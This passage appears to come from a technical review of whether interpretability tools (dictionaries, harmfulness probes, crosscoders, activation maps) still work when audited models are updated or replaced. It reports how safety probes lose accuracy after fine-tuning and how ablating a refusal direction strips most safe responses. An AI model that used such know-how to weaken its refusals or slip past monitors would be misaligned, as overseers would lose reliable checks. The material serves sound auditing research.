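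But the dictionary used different features for the two models. With $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$ as the sets of features active on the same token, they computed

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

and found values between 0.1 and 0.5. Each dictionary allows 100 active features per token, so only about 18 to 67 of the 100 were the same. The researchers call this feature drift. A feature's direction can't drift, because the dictionary is frozen. What drifts is when the feature is active and how strongly.

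A low overlap might also mean that the dictionary describes these unusual activations badly. Galichin and colleagues reject this explanation because reconstruction was only 7 to 9 percent worse overall, but that figure covers all tokens, and the models differ little on the large majority of them. A comparison with random changes of the same size would also help, since even a small change can make features near the cut-off of 100 drop out.

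Their experiment on refusal is stronger evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 dictionary features whose activity rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. They made one list from the chat model's activations and another from the base model's, and only five features appeared on both. They then combined the decoder vectors from each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal in the chat model. Removing the approximation built from the chat list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10 percent, while removing the one built from the base list cut it only to about 70 percent.

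The old dictionary therefore contained features that control refusal in the chat model, but an auditor who chose refusal features by studying the base model would have chosen mostly the wrong ones. The dictionary was also incomplete, since the better approximation of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction.

Feature drift also affects labels. If fine-tuning makes a feature active on harmful requests too, its old label becomes incomplete even though its direction hasn't changed. An auditor can look for such cases by running both models on the same text, finding the features whose activity changed most, and collecting new example passages for them.

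Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether individual features are still useful. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) tracked dictionaries while a model was trained on its own outputs for several generations. In Gemma, reconstruction became much worse in deeper layers, but performance on tests that used individual features for classification or intervention did not decline as much. The clearest lasting loss was in classification at the middle layer, and fine-tuning the dictionary reversed much of it.

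### A harmfulness probe on eight successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, asked the same question about probes. He trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model. The successors were the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 model.

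The training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another how to kill a person. The probe was a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos always tested it on types of prompt he had left out of training.

He also measured how far the "safety direction" had turned. This direction runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. The table gives the probe's AUC and how it changed on each successor. AUC is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one.

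| Base model | AUC on the base | Distilled: change in AUC | Distilled: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUC | Instruction-tuned: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

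The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by amounts comparable to the safety direction's rotation.

With only 450 prompts, these results can't rule out small losses. For the distilled Math model, the 95 percent interval includes losses as large as 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty is larger. A second test used 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful, some of which actually are harmful. In that test, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 on the distilled models and rose by 0.011 to 0.053 on the instruction-tuned ones.

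A probe that only detects alarming words would also keep working after a change of model, so Tsatsos trained classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best of them reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, while the four base-model probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The Llama probe's advantage over the text classifier shrank to 0.03. The probes therefore keep working after a change of model partly because they detect how harmful a prompt sounds.

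AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, but a monitor also needs a threshold for flagging them. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38 to 68 percent on the distilled ones. An auditor who reused a probe with its old threshold could therefore get many more false alarms, even though the AUC had barely changed.

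### Why a probe can survive rotation

A linear probe gives an activation $x$ the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ is its learned weight vector and $b$ an offset. The score depends only on the component of $x$ along $w$. If training moves activations at right angles to $w$, the probe's scores stay exactly the same.

Suppose that in the base model the average safe and unsafe prompts lie one unit apart along the first of two coordinates, and that $w$ is (1, 0). In the successor, the difference between the averages becomes (1, 0.7). The safety direction has turned by 35 degrees, but the probe still measures a separation of 1. The averages are now 1.22 units apart, so the old probe captures 82 percent of the available separation and a new probe could do better. Tsatsos's results fit this picture in one respect, which is that on all eight successors a newly trained probe scored higher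 than the original probe had on the base model.

Training could also turn the safety direction without lengthening it. If the two classes form equally wide, round clouds, a probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation after a rotation by an angle $\theta$. That is 96 percent at 17 degrees and 82 percent at 35 degrees. The effect on AUC is smaller still, because

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

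where $d'$ is the separation measured in units of the clouds' spread and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which flattens out as AUC approaches 1. For the distilled Llama model, a new probe reached 0.930. Keeping 82 percent of that separation would give about 0.886, and Tsatsos measured 0.897 for the old probe.

In all four distilled models, the old probe kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, more than the 82 to 86 percent the angle predicts. One explanation is that $w$ doesn't point exactly along the safety direction, so part of the rotation happens in directions that don't affect the probe. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because the pattern comes from four models and did not hold for the instruction-tuned ones.

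Training may also shift all activations by the same amount along $w$. This adds a constant to every score, which leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged but makes the old threshold wrong. Such a shift could explain the extra false alarms on the distilled models. The probe itself fails when the two classes move closer together or spread out along $w$, and an auditor can't detect either change from the angle between two safety directions.

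### Where frozen probes fail

Tsatsos tested only one kind of probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and many of the probes failed. Duan read activations at six layers and applied up to twelve updates to each model. Some updates quantized the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

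Quantization was almost harmless, with 1.9 percent of the probes losing 0.05 or more in AUC, compared with 43 percent after LoRA and 54 percent after QLoRA. About one in seven fine-tuned cases ended below an AUC of 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. These figures count each layer and training run separately, so the thousands of cases come from only two models and are not independent.

Probe stability varied widely with what the probe detects. Across all updates, 57 percent of the probes for private information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36 percent of the harmfulness probes and 8 percent of the "refusal-compliance" probes. The refusal-compliance probes are the closest to Tsatsos's, because Duan also trained them on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts. Both studies found that probes are stable on that data. Neither result shows that a probe for refusal itself is stable, since XSTest labels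 mark which prompts a model should refuse, not which ones it does refuse.

Duan's harmfulness probes used a different dataset and did worse. He also tested all six layers, including early ones, whereas Tsatsos chose the best layer for each model. Nobody has tested how much each difference contributed to the worse results. Auditors should therefore test each probe at the layer where it will be used, because Duan found that failures were concentrated in particular combinations of probe and layer.

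AUC again understated the damage. The median loss in AUC for the harmfulness probes was only 0.024, but at a threshold that allows 1 percent false positives, the median probe caught 10 percentage points fewer harmful prompts.

In most failures, the updated model still contained the information the probe was trained to detect. When Duan retrained 42 of the probes on the updated models, the median probe recovered 98 percent of what it had lost. He also tried a repair that needs no labels: he ran both versions of a model on the same prompts, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the translated activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC, but the privacy probes returned almost exactly to their original level.

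It also matters which model further training starts from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared Llama, Mistral and other base models with their chat versions. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in both, and steering the chat model with the base model's direction worked. The refusal direction differed, and the base model's direction had little effect on the chat model. Chat training teaches a model to refuse, so an audit of the base model examines refusal before it has fully developed. Duan's updates started from chat models, which had already been trained to refuse.

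A probe's score sometimes falls because further training has changed what the model represents as true. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, fitted truth probes on ordinary factual statements and then fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents that mention invented companies and AI systems. On Qwen3-14B, the frozen probe's AUC for ordinary facts fell from 0.978 to 0.899 in one prompt format. Its AUC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65.

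But the fine-tuned model's answers had also changed. It gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53 percent chance of being real, up from 3 percent. If a probe measures what a model treats as true, a "wrong" score may accurately reflect this change. An auditor who retrained the probe on the correct labels could hide the change.

The way a developer applies an update also affects how well old tools work. Nutter and colleagues trained the same kind of update on the base model and then added it to the chat model's weights. The frozen probe then scored 0.949 instead of 0.899, and the model learned the invented material about equally well.

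### How far each kind of training moves a model

Reinforcement learning seems to change a model's activations much less than distillation does. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared the activations of base models and their successors on the same prompts. The successors included checkpoints of three base models that a public project had trained by reinforcement learning alone, and a similar checkpoint of the Math model. The activations of these checkpoints had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002 on the reinforcement-learning checkpoints. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of his main study because their activations had changed too little to test whether probes still work after a larger change.

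In two other comparisons, reinforcement learning changed models less than supervised fine-tuning or mid-training did. In *RL's Razor* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept a similarity of 0.94 to its base, on a scale where 1 means identical, while supervised fine-tuning on the same task reduced it to 0.56. *PRISM* (2026) followed three 8-billion-parameter models through mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, and then reinforcement learning. In the two models whose weights the researchers analysed, mid-training changed more than 90 percent of the weights by at least 1 percent of their value, while reinforcement learning changed about 5 percent by that much.

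*PRISM* also compared representations with CKA, a similarity measure that is 1 when two models arrange their inputs in the same way. CKA stayed above 0.998 during reinforcement learning in all three models but fell as low as 0.41 during mid-training. Because CKA ignores rotations of the whole space, a probe from one model can fail on another even when their CKA is 1. A high value is encouraging but can't replace testing the probe.

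A dictionary shows which features reinforcement learning changes. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on the pooled activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and its checkpoints, then used it to follow each feature through 13 of the checkpoints. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were four to five times bigger in a late layer than in an early one. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as step breaks and the edges of formulas, and about 86 percent of their growth came in the first 50 training steps. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps, the model also got more answers right regardless of format, so a short run may not show everything a long one changes.

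In one case, reinforcement learning has already made a probe stale. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) probed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for which task a prompt had assigned to which name. While the model trained on a coding reward, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so roughly half the loss came from the old probe no longer fitting the model, and retraining could not recover the rest.

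All of these models are small, and many are old. Tsatsos's base models date from 2024, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. The longest reinforcement-learning run here lasted 2,400 steps on one kind of task, whereas frontier developers use far more computation and train on many kinds of task. The finding that reinforcement learning barely moves activations may not hold for frontier models.

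The newest and largest model in these tests is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and went through large-scale reinforcement learning before its release. Nutter and colleagues fitted a truth probe on the released model, then fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents. The probe's AUC was 1.000 before and after fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a perfect score can hide small changes. The probe was also fitted after the reinforcement learning, so testing whether probes survive frontier reinforcement learning would require fitting one before that stage and checking it afterwards.

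### A cheap check before reusing an old tool

Since neither the angle of rotation nor the type of training reliably predicts failure, an auditor should measure whether the tool works. For a probe, this takes a labelled test set from the earlier audit and access to the successor's activations:

1. Run the predecessor and the successor on the same test prompts and apply the old probe to both, including its original scaling of the activations. Compare the AUC, and also the detection and false-alarm rates at the threshold in use. Some of the prompts should come from a source the probe was not trained on.
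2. Train a new probe on the successor with the old training prompts, at the same layer. This is a small logistic regression and needs no new labels.
3. Train a classifier on the text alone. If it does as well as the probe, the probe adds little on either model.

If the old and new probes do about equally well on the successor, and no worse than the old probe did on the predecessor, the auditor can keep the old probe and reset its threshold. If only the new probe does well, the representation has moved, and the auditor can use the new probe or fit an activation map. If both do worse than before, the successor may represent the property less clearly, or its internal classification of the test statements may have changed, and the auditor needs to look at individual cases.

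In Tsatsos's tests, the margin of error for a change in AUC was as large as 0.04 with 450 prompts and about 0.015 with roughly 2,000. A few hundred prompts are enough to detect a collapse in AUC, but an auditor who wants to rule out a loss of 0.05 should use more. Duan recommends such tests after any fine-tuning, but only spot checks after quantization.

To check a dictionary, the auditor can run both models on a sample of ordinary text and conversations and compare how much of the variance in each model's activations the dictionary leaves unexplained, counting tokens with extreme activations separately. If much more is unexplained in the successor, training the dictionary on a few million more tokens may repair it. The auditor should then compare how often each feature is active in the two models, starting with the features that the earlier audit relied on, and read new example passages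 for any feature whose frequency has changed. These checks do not replace the audit's causal tests.

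## How can models with different architectures be compared?

When a developer changes the architecture, an auditor usually can't run the old probes and dictionaries on the new model. Most simpler comparisons also fail, because they subtract one model's activations from the other's or continue training a dictionary that no longer fits. A crosscoder can still work, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use one across architectures, and they redesigned it for that purpose.

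### What no longer matches

One comparison paired GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model with two predecessors. Their residual streams hold 2,880 and 4,096 numbers per token, respectively. Their tokenizers have vocabularies of 199,998 and 151,643 tokens, so they often split the same sentence in different places.

The other comparison was between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which both use 4,096 numbers per token. Because they were trained separately, they still don't share coordinates, so the cosine similarity between a feature's two decoder vectors is uninformative. Latent scaling also fails, because it fits one model's decoder vector to the other model's activations.

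There is no rule for choosing which layers to compare. Jiralerspong and Bricken used layers near the middle, such as layer 12 of GPT-OSS and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. If one model computes a concept a few layers later than the other, a crosscoder could label the concept as exclusive to one model even though both have it.

The models' activations can also differ in magnitude, and the model with larger activations would dominate the reconstruction error. The researchers therefore rescaled both models' activations to the same median magnitude. They also left out any activation vector with more than twice the median magnitude, since Qwen produced some with ten times the median, especially at the first token.

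### Aligning text across tokenizers

A crosscoder needs one activation from each model for the same piece of text. Suppose one tokenizer treats "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment procedure works like this:

1. Compare the next token from each model as text. If the two match, pair their activations and move on. Here "1989" and "198" do not match.
2. Extend whichever side has the shorter text by one token and compare again. "198" plus "9" now matches "1989".
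3. Pair the activations at the last token of each side, which are "1989" in one model and "9" in the other.
4. If no extension produces a match, discard the rest of that text.

The last token is a sensible choice because attention can carry information from "198" into the model's activation at "9". The researchers hope that this activation represents the whole number, but they have not tested this separately. In a sample of 1,000 texts, the procedure aligned 992 for Llama and Qwen and 991 for the other pair. Most failures were chat transcripts, often with curly quotation marks, emoji or other unusual characters.

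The procedure also skips special tokens, including those that mark turns in a conversation. Many of Gemma's chat-specific features were active mainly on such tokens, so a comparison across architectures may miss many differences in how two models handle conversation.

### Reserving features for each model

An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features, because a slot that serves both models reduces the total error more. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three parts before training: features exclusive to model A ($I_A$), features exclusive to model B ($I_B$) and shared features ($I_S$). A feature in $I_A$ can read only from A's activations and write only to A's reconstruction. Leaving out the constant offsets, the loss is

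$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|h^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} z_i\,d^A_i\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} z_i\,d^B_i\Big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term revives features that have stopped activating by training them to predict the remaining error. It has a small weight, $\alpha = 0.03$. BatchTopK limits active features to an average of 200 per token.

Reserving slots for one model changes what those slots learn. Training adjusts a feature's weights using the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. In an ordinary crosscoder, both models' errors contribute to that gradient. In a slot reserved for model A, only A's error contributes, so the slot will learn a concept exclusive to A over a shared one if the exclusive concept reduces A's error more, even if the shared concept would also have reduced model B's error.

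Anthropic compares the design to a bilingual dictionary with extra sections for words that exist in only one of the languages. The researchers must fix the size of these sections in advance. They mostly gave each model its own 5 percent of 131,072 features, or about 6,550, and training pushes the crosscoder to use them all whether or not the models differ in that many ways. The design forces the relative decoder norm of these features to be exactly 0 or 1, so it can't show which of them are real differences.

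### A test with known concepts

To measure both kinds of error, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each model had 51 concepts that the other lacked. They passed model B's concepts through a random linear transformation and a shift, to imitate the unrelated coordinates of a different architecture. They counted a feature as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.8.

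Across five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer slots than there were concepts, which is probably true of real models. Every design learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with the DFC.

The DFC also usually produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive features represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept at all. An auditor might be able to discard the features that match no concept, because no label would fit them, but a shared concept wrongly marked as exclusive looks like a real difference between the models.

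The DFC also outperformed a crosscoder with designated shared features, but the random transformation put that design at a disadvantage by giving the two models different directions.

Real models come with no list of true concepts to check against, so the researchers tested the shared section by using it to translate directions from Llama to Qwen. They took Llama's directions for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating behaviour, which other researchers' methods can find without a crosscoder. For each direction, they found the ten closest shared features and averaged those features' decoder vectors in Qwen, giving more weight to the closer ones. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy direction made it flatter the user much as Llama did, and steering with the hallucination direction made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. The evidence is limited to sample answers, but it suggests that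 at least some shared features have a similar role in both models.

### The exclusivity score

For the exclusive features, the researchers devised a test that does not depend on the crosscoder:

1. Train a direct linear map, with a constant offset, from one model's activations to the other's.
2. Use it to translate the feature's decoder vector into the other model.
3. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation, at ten strengths, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
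4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the feature's effect did not carry over. The researchers scored a feature only if it had a clear steering effect in its own model, and they checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand. Features from the DFC's exclusive sections scored 5 more often than the features ranked as most exclusive in an ordinary crosscoder. Many of the ordinary crosscoder's features scored 1. Shared features from the two designs scored about the same.

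The scores show that the DFC's exclusive features are harder to translate, but not that the other model lacks them. One Llama feature that scored 5 made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The map probably failed to translate the direction, since it is hard to believe that Qwen has no representation of floating islands. A random sample of features with perfect scores included hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the Django web framework for Qwen.

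The published formula may make such failures more common. It adds the map's constant offset to every translated vector, although the offset should cancel out when translating a direction. This might be why Qwen produced similar repetitive text about "the user" in three of the paper's five examples, even though the features had quite different meanings.

### Llama against Qwen

The researchers trained the DFC on 100 million aligned pairs of activations, half from web text and half from conversations with chatbots. It explained 82 percent of the variance, the same as an ordinary crosscoder.

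The researchers call one of the features exclusive to Qwen Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment. Qwen normally declines to answer when asked about the significance of June 4, 1989. When the researchers subtracted the feature, the model described the protests, the deployment of the military and reports of civilian deaths. When they added it, the model defended the government's policies as aimed at social stability. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries. When the researchers turned up the Taiwan feature, Qwen responded to "What's on your mind?" by declaring itself the only legitimate government of China.

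Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. The model normally listed Singapore, Norway and other small, rich countries when asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement. With the feature added at half its highest natural strength, it put the United States first in one field after another. Subtracting the feature had no clear effect.

The researchers steered each of these two main features on 30 prompts. Each feature had strong effects in the model that the crosscoder assigned it to and almost none in the other. The researchers also asked about other countries, to rule out a general feature for propaganda or national pride. When asked to describe Italy, the steered Llama talked about the United States. But this required steering at five times the feature's highest natural strength, and the answer soon became repetitive. A feature that just represented the United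 States might have had the same effect.

An auditor could not have learned what these features do from their automatic labels. Claude labelled the CCP feature as terms related to human rights issues, dissent and persecution in China, which describes the text that activates it. Only steering showed that the feature pushes the model towards the government's position. Auditors who reuse labels from an earlier audit would need to record both the text that activates a feature and the feature's effect on the model.

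### GPT-OSS against a DeepSeek distillation

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features, because earlier work had shown that a DeepSeek model refuses to discuss topics sensitive to the CCP. The feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text was a surprise, so it is their best evidence that the method can reveal a difference nobody was looking for.

GPT-OSS normally refuses requests for song lyrics. Subtracting the feature made it try to write them, but the lyrics were mostly invented and the text became less coherent. The feature therefore controls the refusal, not the model's memory of the songs. Adding the feature made the model decline to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. The same steering had almost no effect on the DeepSeek model. The researchers did not check whether comparing the two models'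 answers would also have revealed the difference, which it might well have if the prompts had included requests for lyrics.

GPT-OSS also had a feature that made it mention ChatGPT, though only at strengths that had already made its answers less coherent. The DeepSeek model had a CCP alignment feature that worked like Qwen's, but this is a weaker replication than it appears, because the model started from Qwen weights and may have inherited the feature.

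### Most exclusive features were not meaningful differences

The features described above are a tiny part of the features that the two comparisons produced. The table shows how many remained at each stage of the search.

| Model | Reserved slots | Active and interpretable | Flagged by Claude as possibly important | Presented as clear steering results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | about 6,550 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
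| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | about 6,550 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | about 6,550 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | about 6,550 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |

Most of the 1,063 flagged features concerned ordinary safety topics such as violence, hacking or sexual content, and many had a near-duplicate in the other model's exclusive section. Qwen and Llama each had "exclusive" features for jailbreaking prompts, medical misinformation and psychological manipulation, although both models refused such requests in similar ways. The researchers can't tell whether the crosscoder failed to match two versions of the same concept or the models behave alike through different mechanisms. They found no such duplicates for the political features.

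They also stress that when a feature is "exclusive" to one model, the other model may still have the same knowledge but represent it differently. Llama has learned what the CCP's positions are, but it seems to have no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. They recommend using the method to produce candidates, which an auditor must then verify with steering and outside tests.

Claude used the features' labels to choose which ones to flag, working from a list of harmful topics such as discrimination, deception and violence. This makes the search less open-ended than the crosscoder itself. A feature for a new behaviour could be in the dictionary but never reach a human reader if its label sounds harmless or fits none of the listed topics.

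### Results that change from run to run

The researchers trained five DFCs for Llama and Qwen. One reserved 1 percent of the dictionary for each model, one reserved 3 percent, and three reserved 5 percent but used different random seeds.

| Feature | 1% | 3% | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 4 of 5 |
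| Chinese "debt trap" lending | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's status | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's status | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2 of 5 |

Features for Falun Gong, the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea each appeared in only one run. Anthropic calls the findings "reasonably consistent", which is fair for the broadest feature but not for the narrow ones.

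Even the perfect score for CCP alignment depends on matching labels loosely. With seed 2, the corresponding feature covered authoritarian governments in general. With seed 3, it covered sensitive topics about China, including Taiwan, so it may have absorbed the missing Taiwan feature. An ordinary crosscoder also had a broad feature for authoritarian governments, but it ranked below 1,897 others in exclusivity, so few auditors would reach it.

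An auditor could guard against this variation by training several crosscoders and combining their findings. Collecting the activations took about a day on three H100 processors, and training each crosscoder took another day on one. Labelling would add to the work, since the researchers sent Claude about 500,000 queries for each comparison.

### Does reserving slots isolate a difference?

The most thorough independent test used two models with the same architecture. Shportko and colleagues trained 36 DFCs and 12 ordinary crosscoders, with various settings, to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained to call tools. When they replaced the original model's activations with a DFC's reconstruction, the rate at which that model named a correct tool rose from zero to 6 percent on average. If the exclusive section had contained everything the training added, none of it should have reached the original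 model through the shared features. With ordinary crosscoders the rate rose to 9 percent, and the difference between the two designs was not statistically significant.

The reserved slots concentrated the new ability. Steering with the best single feature from the ordinary crosscoder raised correct tool choice by 47.5 percentage points, compared with 65 for the DFC.

The DFC may not be the best choice when the successor is only a fine-tuned copy of its predecessor. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken sometimes found mirrored features, where nearly the same concept appeared in both exclusive sections.

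### Mixture-of-experts and other designs

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which a router sends each token through a few of many small sub-networks. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. To see whether this difference changes what a model represents, Chaudhari and colleagues trained a five-layer model of each kind on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories. Both models used the same number of weights per token. They then compared the models' third layers with a BatchTopK crosscoder that had designated shared features.

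The crosscoder explained about 87 percent of the variance and found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the MoE model. These counts depend heavily on the cutoffs chosen. A feature counted as exclusive if its relative norm was below 0.3 or above 0.7, but the features did not fall into the three clear groups seen when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

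The paper concludes that MoE models learn fewer and more specialised features. That conclusion is doubtful, because the features exclusive to the MoE model were active more often than the shared ones, and specialised features are usually active less often. The researchers also did not examine what the features respond to. Jiralerspong and Bricken's second comparison, which also pairs an MoE model (GPT-OSS-20B) with a dense one (the DeepSeek distillation), is better evidence that a crosscoder can find interpretable differences between the two designs.

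A larger change in architecture need not produce more differences. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Oruganti, 2026) compares Pythia with Mamba, a model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Oruganti matched sparse autoencoder features by the tokens on which they were active, over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. Almost all of Mamba's features (99.98 percent) had a Jaccard similarity above 0.35 with some Pythia feature, where Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The few features without a match included detectors for the ends of documents, which Oruganti suspects help Mamba reset its state.

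The threshold is lenient enough that two features, each active on 100 tokens, pass if they share 52 of them, so many matched features could still differ in meaning. But the number of exclusive features found depends heavily on the method. A search for counterparts found almost none, while a DFC has thousands because its designers reserved slots for them.

### The comparison an auditor needs

The largest model in these studies has 20 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied the DFC to frontier models. A larger model probably represents more concepts, which would make dictionary slots scarcer and the list of candidates longer.

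Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared models from rival companies in different countries, where large political differences were likely. An auditor would more often compare two successive flagship models from one developer, which none of these studies did. Such models probably share much of their training data and most of their policies, so they may have fewer real differences, and more of the reserved slots may go to false ones. The differences that matter could also be narrow, like the Taiwan and Hong Kong features that appeared in only two of five runs.

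None of these studies planted a known behaviour in one model of a cross-architecture pair, so they don't show how often the method misses a real difference. Even a reliable DFC would have to be retrained for every new pair of models. Shared dictionaries such as *SharedSAE* are meant to reduce this retraining.

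## Can tools and labels be carried to a separately trained model?

A successor pretrained from scratch doesn't share its predecessor's activation coordinates. But researchers can run both models on the same text and compare the activations to find how one model's directions correspond to the other's. They have used this to transfer single directions, whole dictionaries and written labels. Their findings seem to conflict, since some report almost complete transfer and others almost none.

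### Translating a direction with an activation map

An activation map is a learned linear function that translates one model's activations into another's. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted such maps for all 110 ordered source-target pairs of 11 chat models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and recorded the activations at each prompt's last token. They used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the target's activations from the source's.

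They used the maps to transfer three tools. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, and adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. The correctness direction is the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers to 50 multiple-choice questions. It is used to pick the candidate answer whose activation lies furthest along it. The sentiment probe separates positive from negative film reviews.

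For refusal and correctness, they measured recovery, the share of the effect of the target's own tool that the carried tool reproduces:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0}$$

$E_0$ is the result without any tool. If the target's own direction raises refusals of harmless prompts from 0 to 80 percent and the carried direction raises them to 40 percent, recovery is 50 percent. For sentiment, the comparison used accuracy, which averaged 89.5 percent for the targets' own probes. ARC consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

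| Text used to fit the map | Refusal: recovery | ARC: recovery | TruthfulQA: recovery | Sentiment: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the tool reads | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
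| Control: a random direction carried through the first map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

In the control, a random push of the same size didn't have these effects. Negative values mean the tool chose answers less well than the model does by its own probabilities. The refusal results cover 100 pairs because one model refused too rarely to serve as a target. The 102 percent figure compares carried directions with the target's own at a single steering strength, so it doesn't mean that carried directions are better. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95 percent in the one run that measured it.

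For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough to raise average recovery to 102 percent. Of 500 runs with different random prompts, 97 percent recovered at least 80 percent of the effect, though the weakest recovered 44 percent. Recovery rose more slowly for correctness. On ARC, ten extra questions raised it to a little over 40 percent, and it took 200 to reach 88 percent.

With the extra prompts, refusal transferred as well between families as within them, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model could steer one with 70 billion. Source size did matter on ARC, where sources with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86 percent or more on average, while the two smallest did much worse on some targets.

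### The map has to cover what the tool reads

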